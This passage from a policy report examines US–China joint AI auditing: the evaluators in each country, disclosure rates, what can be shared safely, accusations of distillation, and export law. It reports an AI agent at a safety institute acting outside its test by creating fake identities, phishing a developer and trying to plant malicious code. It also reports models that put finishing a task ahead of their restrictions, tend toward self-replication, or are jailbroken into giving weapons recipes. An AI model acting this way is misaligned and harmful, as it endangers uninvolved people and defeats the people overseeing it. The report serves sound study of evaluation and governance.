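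There is less public information about the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). It acts as a safety institute for the city of Beijing. Its director is Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks. Singer and colleagues say only that it "appears" to test Chinese models. It has published a method for making models safer after further training, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* mentions a tool it released for checking the security of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. That would be enough for an exchange about tools, but a partner would need to see more of its test results before relying on them.

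BAAI is better known for bringing people together. It has held AI safety sessions at its annual conference and helped run the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint warnings. It has also worked with Singapore on red-teaming, so it has some experience of joint testing with a foreign government. But it develops advanced AI itself, and its place on the US Entity List makes it an awkward partner for Americans, though Singapore or Britain could work with it more easily.

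Private testing companies have begun to appear too. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek's version 4.1 and found that it sometimes put finishing a task ahead of the restrictions on it, though it was much safer than earlier DeepSeek models. Fangcun's chief executive added that the company had not found problems specific to DeepSeek. That may be a fair description of a problem common to many models, or it may reflect a small company's reluctance to offend a national champion. Because Global Times is a state newspaper, readers cannot tell from its report which is true.

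### What Chinese rules let evaluators see

China's binding rules on generative AI let regulators inspect algorithms, training data and how people labelled that data, but Concordia AI and other outside evaluators have no such right. The main rules, the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, apply to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that some providers must complete security assessments and file with the authorities before launch, and must then control content, protect users and label what the AI generates.

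The focus on services leaves a gap. Zhao said that merely publishing a model's weights may not count as providing a service to the public, even though other people can then build services on the model. In 2025, a group of Chinese legal experts and industry figures, including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, wrote in *Science* that Chinese rules exempt AI research and the open release of models, according to Concordia AI. The group suggested more caution with frontier models and urged developers to provide better evidence of safety.

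The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* addresses frontier risks more directly but has no legal force. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published it on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies helped to draft it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. The framework lists self-improving models among the risks, but an evaluator cannot use it to demand training records. Regulators could still make parts of it binding, and the Cyberspace Administration can press companies in the meantime.

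Other rules add little access. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, it added an article in which the state promises better monitoring and evaluation of AI risks, but it gave developers no new duties. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led the drafting of a proposed AI law, has said China's approach to frontier AI relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government, and doesn't require regular red-teaming.

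Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but, as in the United States, they don't have to tell the public. Alex Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, describes how the state can also limit voluntary disclosure. Z.ai published a list of software flaws found by its GLM-5.3 model and said the list included only flaws that were already public. The list later disappeared from Z.ai's website, where the company now says that future findings will go through state databases. A Chinese partner that found software flaws during a joint hacking test might also have to send them through those databases.

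### Chinese commitments and disclosure rates

Chinese companies have made safety promises that resemble Western ones. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments organized by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. These closely followed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers from several countries had made in Seoul that May. The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks and say what they would do if a model crossed them. CnAISDA presented a slightly expanded version of the Chinese commitments in July 2025, but DeepSeek did not sign it. Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax also signed the Seoul commitments, in 2024 or February 2025. According to AI Frontiers, none of the three had fulfilled them by October 2025, and compliance elsewhere was patchy.

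Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*, released in July, found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluation results with at least one release over the past year. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites the figure as a reason for Beijing to demand more of its own industry before trying to set global rules.

A second count, by the American research firm SemiAnalysis, looks much worse. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm examined 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for 31, or 3.6 percent. Only nine models had results available by launch day. The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

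The two figures differ mainly because Concordia counted companies and SemiAnalysis counted models. A company that releases 50 models and publishes results for one would satisfy Concordia's measure and score 2 percent on SemiAnalysis's. SemiAnalysis also went back to 2021, when there was less pressure to publish such tests, and gave no comparable figure for American companies, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish safety reports for some of their major models. Its most telling finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control, the dangers that most concern foreign evaluators.

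Companies disclose little, so a Chinese evaluator often has no developer results to verify. This doesn't prove that the companies ignore safety, because they may have run tests that they didn't publish. CAICT may be able to obtain some unpublished results through its contacts with companies, but a partner would gain little from results that it couldn't share or publish.

### Western evaluators by the same standards

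Western evaluators have publicly shown more technical skill, but in 2026 a serious weakness emerged in how they contain dangerous models. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, summarizes an incident at the UK AI Security Institute between 25 and 28 July. AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs of hacking tests, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by creating fake identities, sending targeted phishing emails and trying to persuade a developer to approve the code. The institute noticed unusual internet traffic, contained the incident in about an hour and published a report within days.

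Misconfigured tests in 2026 also involved Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models. Such mistakes can put people at risk who never agreed to take part, because a model with strong hacking skills may treat a real computer as part of the exercise. Chinese developers have had problems too. Colville found descriptions in their technical papers of agents exploiting network access that their test environments allowed, and sometimes crashing internal systems, but no admission that an agent had broken out of a properly secured environment. Before two teams run a hacking test together, each should show the other how it isolates its models, even if both have good reputations and their governments are friendly.

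METR and Apollo Research are technically skilled, but they depend on developers for access. METR works inside Anthropic, and both organizations work with OpenAI, only because those companies invited them. If either company withdrew its invitation, the evaluators would lose much of what makes their work valuable. To avoid this, they might soften a report even if no one asked them to. The developers also have a reason to keep admitting them. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, partly because it works with a range of outside testers.

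Money can create a similar conflict of interest. Irregular's customers include AI developers, so it could lose future work if it writes a harsh report. Any auditor paid directly by developers would face the same conflict, and auditors need funding from somewhere because even a basic audit costs several hundred thousand dollars. Accountants have long worked under this conflict and rely on professional rules and the threat of lawsuits to limit it, but AI auditing has few such protections so far.

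AVERI works on standards and advocacy, so it could not replicate a Chinese test result. TC260 might be its closest Chinese counterpart, since both are concerned with defining good practice. AVERI's founder has useful experience from OpenAI, but a Chinese institute run by a former DeepSeek executive would face questions about whose interests it served.

CAISI has strong testing skills and direct ties to political leaders. Those ties showed in the Commerce Secretary's triumphant framing of its DeepSeek results and in the reported pause on its publications. If belonging to a ministry rules out CAICT, the same reasoning should apply to CAISI. The important difference is that CAISI usually names the models it tests and describes its methods in enough detail for others to repeat part of the work.

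A government body's ties can also be useful, because officials are more likely to act on its findings. Asia Society argues that the official dialogue needs agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds, coordinate economic and security interests, and approve follow-up. Without such agencies, it writes, the two presidents' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". No single agency in either country does all of this. CAISI and CAICT are closer to the officials needed for this work than METR or Concordia AI, which mostly can only publish and persuade.

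### Embedded evaluators

In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes the proposal as the first part of a plan that also includes common safety standards among developers and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. Musk also suggested that rival companies test one another's models before release. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that companies already had good reasons to move at a safe pace.

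The clearest progress since then has been at Anthropic, where the six METR researchers began work in October. OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators are the nearest equivalent. Both arrangements are voluntary. The evaluators can warn the company and, within limits, the public, but the company decides whether to release the model.

A Chinese provider cannot simply refuse a regulator's inspection, so the regulator has more formal power than METR. But the regulator's rules mostly concern applications and their effects on users, and it doesn't have to publish what it learns. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have admitted an independent evaluator on terms like METR's. If DeepSeek or Z.ai invited Concordia AI to work inside the company and publish what it found, foreign evaluators would have a much stronger potential partner.

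Embedded evaluators are unlikely to come from the rival country soon. Amodei's essay also supports blocking chip sales to China and preventing the theft of model weights, so it would be surprising if he gave a Chinese institute employee-level access. A more modest arrangement might work, in which Concordia suggests a test to METR, and METR's researchers run it inside Anthropic and publish what their agreement allows. Concordia would still have to trust METR, but it would learn something about a closed model without entering the company.

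The table rates the candidates on what they have made public. A partner might know more after private discussions.

| Organization | Technical skill | Independence | Access to developers | Authority to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CnAISDA | No testing of its own | Government-backed | Through its members | Can advise the government |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Strong for published models | State-backed; builds models | Little public evidence | Influence only |
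| Concordia AI | Strong for released models | Outside government; works under Chinese law | Little beyond released models | None |
| CAICT | Regular tests, often hard to repeat | Part of a ministry | Companies register for tests | Influence through the ministry and industry |
| Beijing-AISI | Useful tools; few public test results | Tied to the city government | Little public evidence | Unclear |
| BAAI | Research and some red-teaming | State-backed; builds models | Little public evidence | Influence only |
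| METR | Strong | Non-profit; needs developers' consent | Deep at several companies | Can publish, within limits |
| Apollo Research | Strong | Needs developers' consent | Deep access possible at OpenAI | None over releases |
| Irregular | Security specialist; 2026 tests raise doubts | Developers are customers | Through work for them | None |
| AVERI | Standards, not model testing | Non-profit; founder came from OpenAI | Little public evidence | None |
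| CAISI | Strong | Part of government | Has tested American models with filters off | Can inform government decisions |

### The objection that no Chinese body is free of the party-state

Critics can object that these distinctions between Chinese organizations matter little, because the Communist Party can influence all of them. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. CAICT is part of the state, and ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* lists a Ministry of Public Security affiliate as a co-author of one of CAICT's reports. Concordia AI is not a government institute, but it needs to keep working in Beijing. Any of them might run a careful test and then withhold a result that embarrassed an important company or the government.

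Some evidence supports this objection. CAICT withholds most names, and Z.ai's list of software flaws moved into official channels. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* also reports that close state supervision did not protect leading Chinese models from simple attacks. Using a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, China Media Project obtained instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives from DeepSeek-R1, and similar recipes from Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. Chinese regulators had long focused on political content, so their authority over companies did not guarantee attention to these dangers.

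But Chinese organizations have published many embarrassing findings. Shanghai AI Lab found that over half of the 21 models it tested tended towards uncontrolled self-replication, and CAICT found that most coding models had inadequate safeguards. Concordia drew attention to the developers that published no safety results. These publications show that the party does not suppress every embarrassing technical finding. They do not show whether it would allow findings about military use or senior officials to be published, and a foreign partner should avoid relying on Chinese organizations for either.

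Supporters of cooperation can also reply that a technical result doesn't depend on the character of the person who reports it. METR could run Shanghai AI Lab's two self-replication scenarios on the open-weight models in the study. If the lab had invented or badly misjudged its results, the new runs would probably reveal it. A Chinese team could do the same with METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen. This is a good reply when both teams have the model, prompts and grading rules.

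Repeating tests doesn't help with results that nobody publishes. Suppose a Chinese institute tests ten models and releases only the eight reassuring results. A foreign team could repeat all eight tests, get the same scores and still be misled. An American institute could mislead its partner in the same way. The partners could reduce this risk by naming the models and tests in advance and agreeing to publish every result, or to note when someone prevented them from publishing one. If an institute refused those terms, a foreign evaluator would learn more about its independence from the refusal than from its formal ties to the government.

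Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI already have the skills for joint audits of open-weight models, and METR, Apollo Research and CAISI could be their counterparts. An audit inside a Chinese developer is much further off, because no Chinese organization has yet shown that it has both deep access to a company and the freedom to publish its findings.

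## Which subjects can be shared safely

Evaluators who respect each other's skill still have to decide what to share. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries wanted fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. Some subjects in AI testing can be shared safely for the same reason, but explaining others would reveal much of what a rival wants to know.

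### Four risks in four areas of work

Bucknall and colleagues looked for four risks that rivals run when they work together on AI safety:

- The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, has made them both safer and more capable.
- It could help the rival in particular, through the results or through knowledge and equipment that come with the project.
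- It could expose sensitive information about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a country's computer networks.
- It could give a partner an opening to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

They then judged how serious each risk was in four areas: research on verification methods, protocols (written procedures and best practices, including company safety frameworks and common definitions of an AI incident), infrastructure (shared computers and software), and evaluations.

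| Area | Advances AI capabilities overall | Advances a rival's capabilities | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Minimal: it confirms claims about a system and rarely improves the system | Minimal: the parties can limit it to properties they all know about | Minimal to moderate: some methods require details of each side's hardware | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor that fakes compliance, though open development makes this harder |
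| Protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: the parties can keep to what they all know | Minimal: they can leave out national security topics | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states sometimes use standards for their own ends |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools can also speed up AI development | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the tools too, but sharing them makes this easier to notice | Moderate: building on existing national systems may reveal how they work | Moderate: a partner could misuse computing power or tamper with the system |
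| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: tests may include ways to draw out stronger performance | Minimal to moderate: a rival could learn those techniques | Moderate: hacking and weapons tests require specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: shared test questions pose little danger, but access to a model poses more |

None of the ratings is higher than moderate. Evaluations rate half a step worse than verification on three of the risks and the same on the fourth. Bucknall and colleagues therefore consider verification and protocols easier subjects for rivals to cooperate on, but they don't advise against working together on the other two.

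The difference comes largely from how open-ended the work is. People who verify a claim can agree beforehand exactly what they will check, but an evaluator is trying to discover what a model can do, which may require the best available techniques and expert knowledge of a dangerous field.

Verification is rated as one of the easy subjects because the ratings apply to research on methods. A deep audit is harder because it needs access that companies rarely grant. Two teams could design a way to prove how much computing power a training run used and test it on a small model of their own. If they used the method in a rival's data centre, the inspectors might learn what hardware the centre contains and how its owners protect it.

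The ratings are informed judgments, and none of the 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation, so researchers in Beijing might rate some of the risks differently. Bucknall and colleagues chose not to assess the benefits, so a low risk rating doesn't mean a subject is worth discussing. A protocol that told developers to "test models carefully" would carry almost no risk and help nobody. One that specified the tests would be more useful, but the parties would have to reveal more to write it.

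### Harmless and sensitive parts of an evaluation

Evaluators can share research on whether tests are reliable with little risk. For example, two teams could compare ways of detecting whether a model saw the test questions during training, such as changing the numbers in published mathematics problems to see whether the score falls. Neither team would have to reveal anything about its own country's models.

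Safety tests in several languages are also fairly easy to share. A Chinese team could write a request for a fake parcel-delivery message in natural Mandarin, and a British team could check whether a model that refuses the request in English also refuses it in Mandarin. Bucknall and colleagues think global cooperation would be especially useful here because such tests need knowledge of many languages and cultures.

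Sharing statistical methods reveals even less. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10 percent of attempts. A team that tries once will probably report a failure, while a team that tries ten times has about a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The teams could agree on the number of attempts and how to report them without discussing hacking.

Elicitation is harder to share because a technique that makes a test more accurate can also make a product better. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Evaluators can use the instruction to get closer to a model's true limits, and developers have built it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. That instruction has been public for years, but if an American team shared an unpublished technique that raised hacking scores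 by ten points, a Chinese developer might use it to get the same gain from its own model. An American developer could do the same with a Chinese technique.

But elicitation is also one of the things evaluators most need to compare. Differences in elicitation explained the gap between the teams' reading scores in the international network's pilot. Rivals could get some of the benefit without revealing their techniques by sharing how many attempts they allowed, how many days they spent improving the prompt, and whether the model had tools. They could also compare techniques on harmless tasks, where Bucknall and colleagues expect less risk. Some risk would remain, because a technique that helps a model with school mathematics may also help it with harmful tasks.

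The content of tests for dangerous abilities is the most sensitive part. Writing a realistic test of whether a model could attack a power grid may require knowing how a real grid is protected. In biology, graders need an answer key to tell whether a model's advice would work, and that key would also help anyone attempting the procedure. In tests of a model's nuclear knowledge, an official who marks an answer as too revealing may also confirm that it is correct.

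Scores on tests for dangerous abilities can also be risky, because a developer who wants such an ability can use them to measure progress towards it. Scores on safety tests can be useful, since developers who compete for a high score may make their models safer.

Knight and Singer suggest that the two countries discuss how to run biology studies while withholding the prompts and biological details, which fits this division well. The two sides could also use software that keeps one side's questions and the other side's model secret, as early trials have done. But a tester who receives only a score can't read the transcripts, and the network's teams found many of their mistakes by reading transcripts.

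Bucknall and colleagues also think it is less risky for rivals to cooperate on testing the systems that monitor AI models than on testing the models themselves. That seems right for general test designs, but sharing the results seems less safe, because a list of ways to defeat OpenAI's monitoring, like those METR and Redwood Research helped find, would help an attacker.

### Subjects on which the two countries already agree

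A safe subject is of little use unless both sides care about it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common concerns in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents. They collected these in April 2024 and included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what institutions told audiences at home.

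Researchers fluent in English and Chinese read the documents line by line in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or type of governance they discussed. Two authors then separately judged the overlap on each topic and settled their differences by discussion. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material showed a shared understanding, moderate if there was some agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

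| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and the public together |
| Moderate | Systems that fail in unusual conditions; bias; models that people cannot interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; technical measures such as labels on AI-generated content; evaluations; adversarial testing; external auditing; licensing or registration |
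| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot projects |

The documents' positions on external auditing differed more than the shared phrase suggests. American companies had promised the White House to allow independent testing, partly because outsiders might find problems a company had missed. An Alibaba white paper presented a neutral third party as an option for companies that couldn't do their own security evaluations. A draft law by Chinese scholars would have required yearly risk assessments of critical AI systems, but developers could have done these themselves. When an American auditor talks about independence, a Chinese developer might therefore be thinking of a contractor.

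The two countries also differed over evaluations. Both wanted standard tests before and after release, but CAICT's safety benchmark put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in a subcategory with gambling and pornography. That kind of test measures whether a model produces forbidden text. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused more on whether a model made a weapon easier to build than it would be with the internet alone, and a model could pass a test for one and fail a test for the other. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that a Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard and removed the mention from a later draft.

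These findings are a useful guide to vocabulary but a weak guide to current policy. Much of the American material came from Biden's order, which President Trump has since rescinded. Chinese guidance now deals more directly with loss of control, as the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* shows. Siddiqui and colleagues did not formally measure agreement between the people who labelled the passages, so it is hard to tell how closely another team's ratings would match. Official documents also don't show what their authors do in practice.

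Siddiqui and colleagues recommend discussing different subjects in different settings. Governments would discuss dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced AI away from non-state groups. Standards bodies would work on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing for commercial products, and avoid national security. Industry groups would discuss labels on AI-generated content. Unofficial dialogues would cover newer ideas, such as using AI to evaluate other AI systems or requiring developers to register models above a certain size.

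*Topics for track IIs* (2024), by Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, examines what experts can discuss about advanced AI in unofficial dialogues without leaking sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues cite it for a non-technical topic, the lessons countries have learned from regulating AI. An American expert could explain why a reporting rule had failed without mentioning any test questions, though this would help regulators more than auditors.

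Recommending government talks about dangerous capabilities is compatible with the caution about evaluations if officials agree on which dangers to test for and what result should cause alarm, without sharing the test content. That would mostly be what Bucknall and colleagues call work on protocols. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both papers, so their agreement on this point is weaker support than two unconnected studies would provide.

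### The accusations of distillation

Americans who want less technical contact with China gained a strong argument in 2026. In February, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

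The White House took up the complaint in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, said such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In July, the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable. Kratsios also defended distillation itself, which developers commonly use to make smaller and cheaper models. He objected to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

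The most formal accusation came on 8 September, in the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

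According to the agencies, the firms reached the models through ordinary developer access, cloud providers, and resellers that hid who the users were. They also used "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that get around the American companies' geographic restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. When a company blocked one route, their software switched to another. The firms used some methods to extract the models' chains of thought and others to check the answers for signs that an American company was deliberately making them worse.

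China's embassy in Washington called the accusation a "deliberate attack" on the development of Chinese AI, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry said China's progress reflected its own scientific strength, told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations, and called for more cooperation on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The timing was awkward because Washington was preparing for Xi's visit and a dialogue on AI safety, according to Anews' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of malicious copying of AI technology* (2026).

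The public evidence of access is stronger than the evidence of its effect. Anthropic's figures are specific, and an embassy's general denial doesn't explain 24,000 accounts. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders can't check its account records or how it linked the accounts to particular laboratories. OpenAI's separate complaint makes the pattern more believable, at least for DeepSeek.

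It is much harder to know how much distillation improved the Chinese models. In a passage CNN quotes, the agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy. Large-scale collection shows that a company wanted the answers, but not how well its model would have performed without them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic has attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, but that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI industry.

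The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that a small gain for a rival could grow if a distilled model can speed up work on the next one, so the effect may be worrying even if it has been modest so far. MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

### What distillation means for joint auditing

The accusations are that companies took answers from closed models without permission. They have little bearing on a joint test of an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model and collect unlimited answers. They also have little bearing on an exchange about translation, grading rules or statistics, since a formula for calculating error, for example, doesn't help a Chinese developer distil Claude.

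Distillation is a greater concern when a Chinese partner would query a closed American model, although a basic test would involve few queries. If the partner sent 300 prompts ten times each, it would receive 3,000 answers, compared with the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported. Many answers to harmful requests would be refusals, which are of little use for training a more capable model. The risk would rise if the partner could see full chains of thought, as auditors can even at the lowest assurance level, because these show how the model reaches an answer. White-box access would be far riskier, since someone who copied the weights would not need to distil the model.

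The choice of partner matters too. None of the six accused companies is an independent evaluator. Concordia AI doesn't build frontier models, so it would have less use for the answers than Shanghai AI Lab, which builds models. If the agencies are right that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, American companies will also want to know who else could obtain a partner's records.

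Auditing and distillation overlap most directly in elicitation. Evaluators want a model's best answers to measure its limits, and distillers want them as training material. A technique for getting fuller reasoning out of a closed model would help both, as would a method for detecting when a provider has secretly substituted a weaker version. Auditors need such a method, but the agencies say Chinese firms already check for similar countermeasures. American evaluators have good reason to keep their best elicitation and detection methods private, even if they share almost everything else.

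American defences against distillation could also distort legitimate evaluations. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, reports that US agencies advised companies to alter their answers to suspected distillers, or to route them to weaker models without telling them. A Chinese evaluator who sends thousands of carefully designed prompts may look much like a distiller. If the company secretly weakened its answers, the evaluator would underestimate the model's abilities and might publish a reassuring result about a dangerous system.

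An account registered to a named evaluator would reduce this problem. The developer could limit the number of queries, hide the chain of thought, keep a log, and promise to serve the same model throughout. Where legal, this would give the developer more control than it has over an anonymous customer, and the evaluator could be more confident about which model it had tested.

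## What the law allows

Neither the United States nor China has a law about joint AI audits. Evaluators have to follow AI companies' contracts, as well as export controls, data laws and security laws that legislators mostly wrote for other activities. As of early December 2026, these rules allow a wide range of work that the partners intend to publish. They are stricter about unpublished test code, and strictest about a Chinese developer's internal records. The American rules changed several times during 2026, once with immediate effect.

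### What the United States treats as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology and software as well as goods. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce, use or maintain an item, so an email can be an export. Under section 734.13, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, even in conversation, is a "deemed export" to that person's country. Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

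Many exports need no licence. Whether one is required depends on how BIS classifies the material, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Most ordinary software belongs to a residual class called EAR99, which Americans can send to most recipients in China without a licence. BIS controls some tools more tightly, including, since March 2022, certain software for creating or delivering programs that break into computers. A set of fraud prompts in Mandarin would probably be EAR99, but a tool built to generate working attacks might not be.

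The regulations don't apply to published information. Under Section 734.7, material is published once the public can get it, for example from an open website, and is free to pass it on. A manuscript, dataset or algorithm also counts as published when a researcher sends it to a foreign co-author with the intention of publishing it.

Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to restrict for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion doesn't cover the materials that go into the research. If a developer lent METR secret source code for a study that METR intended to publish, the study's results could be excluded but the code would not be. The developer may check the draft for its own confidential information, but if it could veto the whole paper, the results might not be excluded either.

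### Chinese organizations on the Entity List

Americans need a licence to send almost anything subject to the export regulations, usually including EAR99 software, to an organization on the Entity List. BIS added Zhipu (Z.ai) in January 2025 and BAAI in March 2025, citing military uses of their AI work. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. BIS generally presumes it will refuse licences for such organizations. Shanghai AI Lab, Tsinghua, CAICT and Concordia AI don't appear to be on the list, but BIS can add a name without warning, so an evaluator should search the current list before each transfer.

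The list restricts what Americans send but has little effect on what they receive, so they can still test Z.ai's published models. An American can also discuss published research with BAAI's scientists, but would need a licence to send them an unpublished grading script, or to send it to another laboratory knowing that BAAI would get it.

The restrictions may soon apply to many more organizations. In September 2025, BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which would extend them to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed organizations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) suspends the rule until 10 January 2027. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) explains that the United States and China agreed in September to extend their trade truce to the same date. If the suspension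 ends then, an evaluator will have to check who owns a Chinese partner as well as whether the partner is listed.

China has similar lists. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that in April 2025 China banned exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American organizations. It has suspended the ban for another two months from 10 November 2026, though exporters must still apply for a licence. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that China also extended, for the same period, its suspension of a measure that barred 11 American organizations from trading with China or making new investments there. Neither measure is about AI evaluation, but China could cut off an American auditor with a new listing as suddenly as BIS can cut off a Chinese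 laboratory.

Since September 2022, BIS has also allowed Americans to release less sensitive technology and software to listed organizations without a licence for work on standards. It revised this allowance in July 2024. The 2022 definition of standards work covers voluntary standards that the participants intend to publish, including procedures for checking whether a product meets them. American and Chinese experts could therefore probably draft a published standard for reporting elicitation effort, even if someone from BAAI took part. The allowance wouldn't cover a private testing project merely because the partners called it standards work.

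### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model. As written, the order also excluded evaluators in allied countries. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* reports that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no specific details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

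Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models and found that several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is correct, the order denied British and Canadian users an ability that a Chinese company already offered.

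Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by lawyers at Mayer Brown, identifies two powers that the department relied on for these controls. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The lawyers knew of no earlier case in which the department had used such grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

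The order also treated remote use of a model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had advised that a company doesn't export anything by letting foreigners use software on its servers, provided it transfers no technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked that power. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company could breach such an order if a foreign employee used an internal tool that sent requests to Fable 5, even if the employee never logged in to the model.

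The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June, it exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, it withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the Commerce Secretary's announcement, which states that deemed exports no longer need a licence either. After the withdrawal, Anthropic still limited Mythos 5 to selected organizations and was discussing wider access with the government, but no export order required these limits.

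The dispute over the government's powers is unresolved. The government attributed the withdrawal to a new assessment of the risk, so it has not conceded that it lacked the authority to issue the order. A customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order, but the withdrawal may leave the court with little to decide. The government could therefore still stop a joint test in an afternoon by sending another letter.

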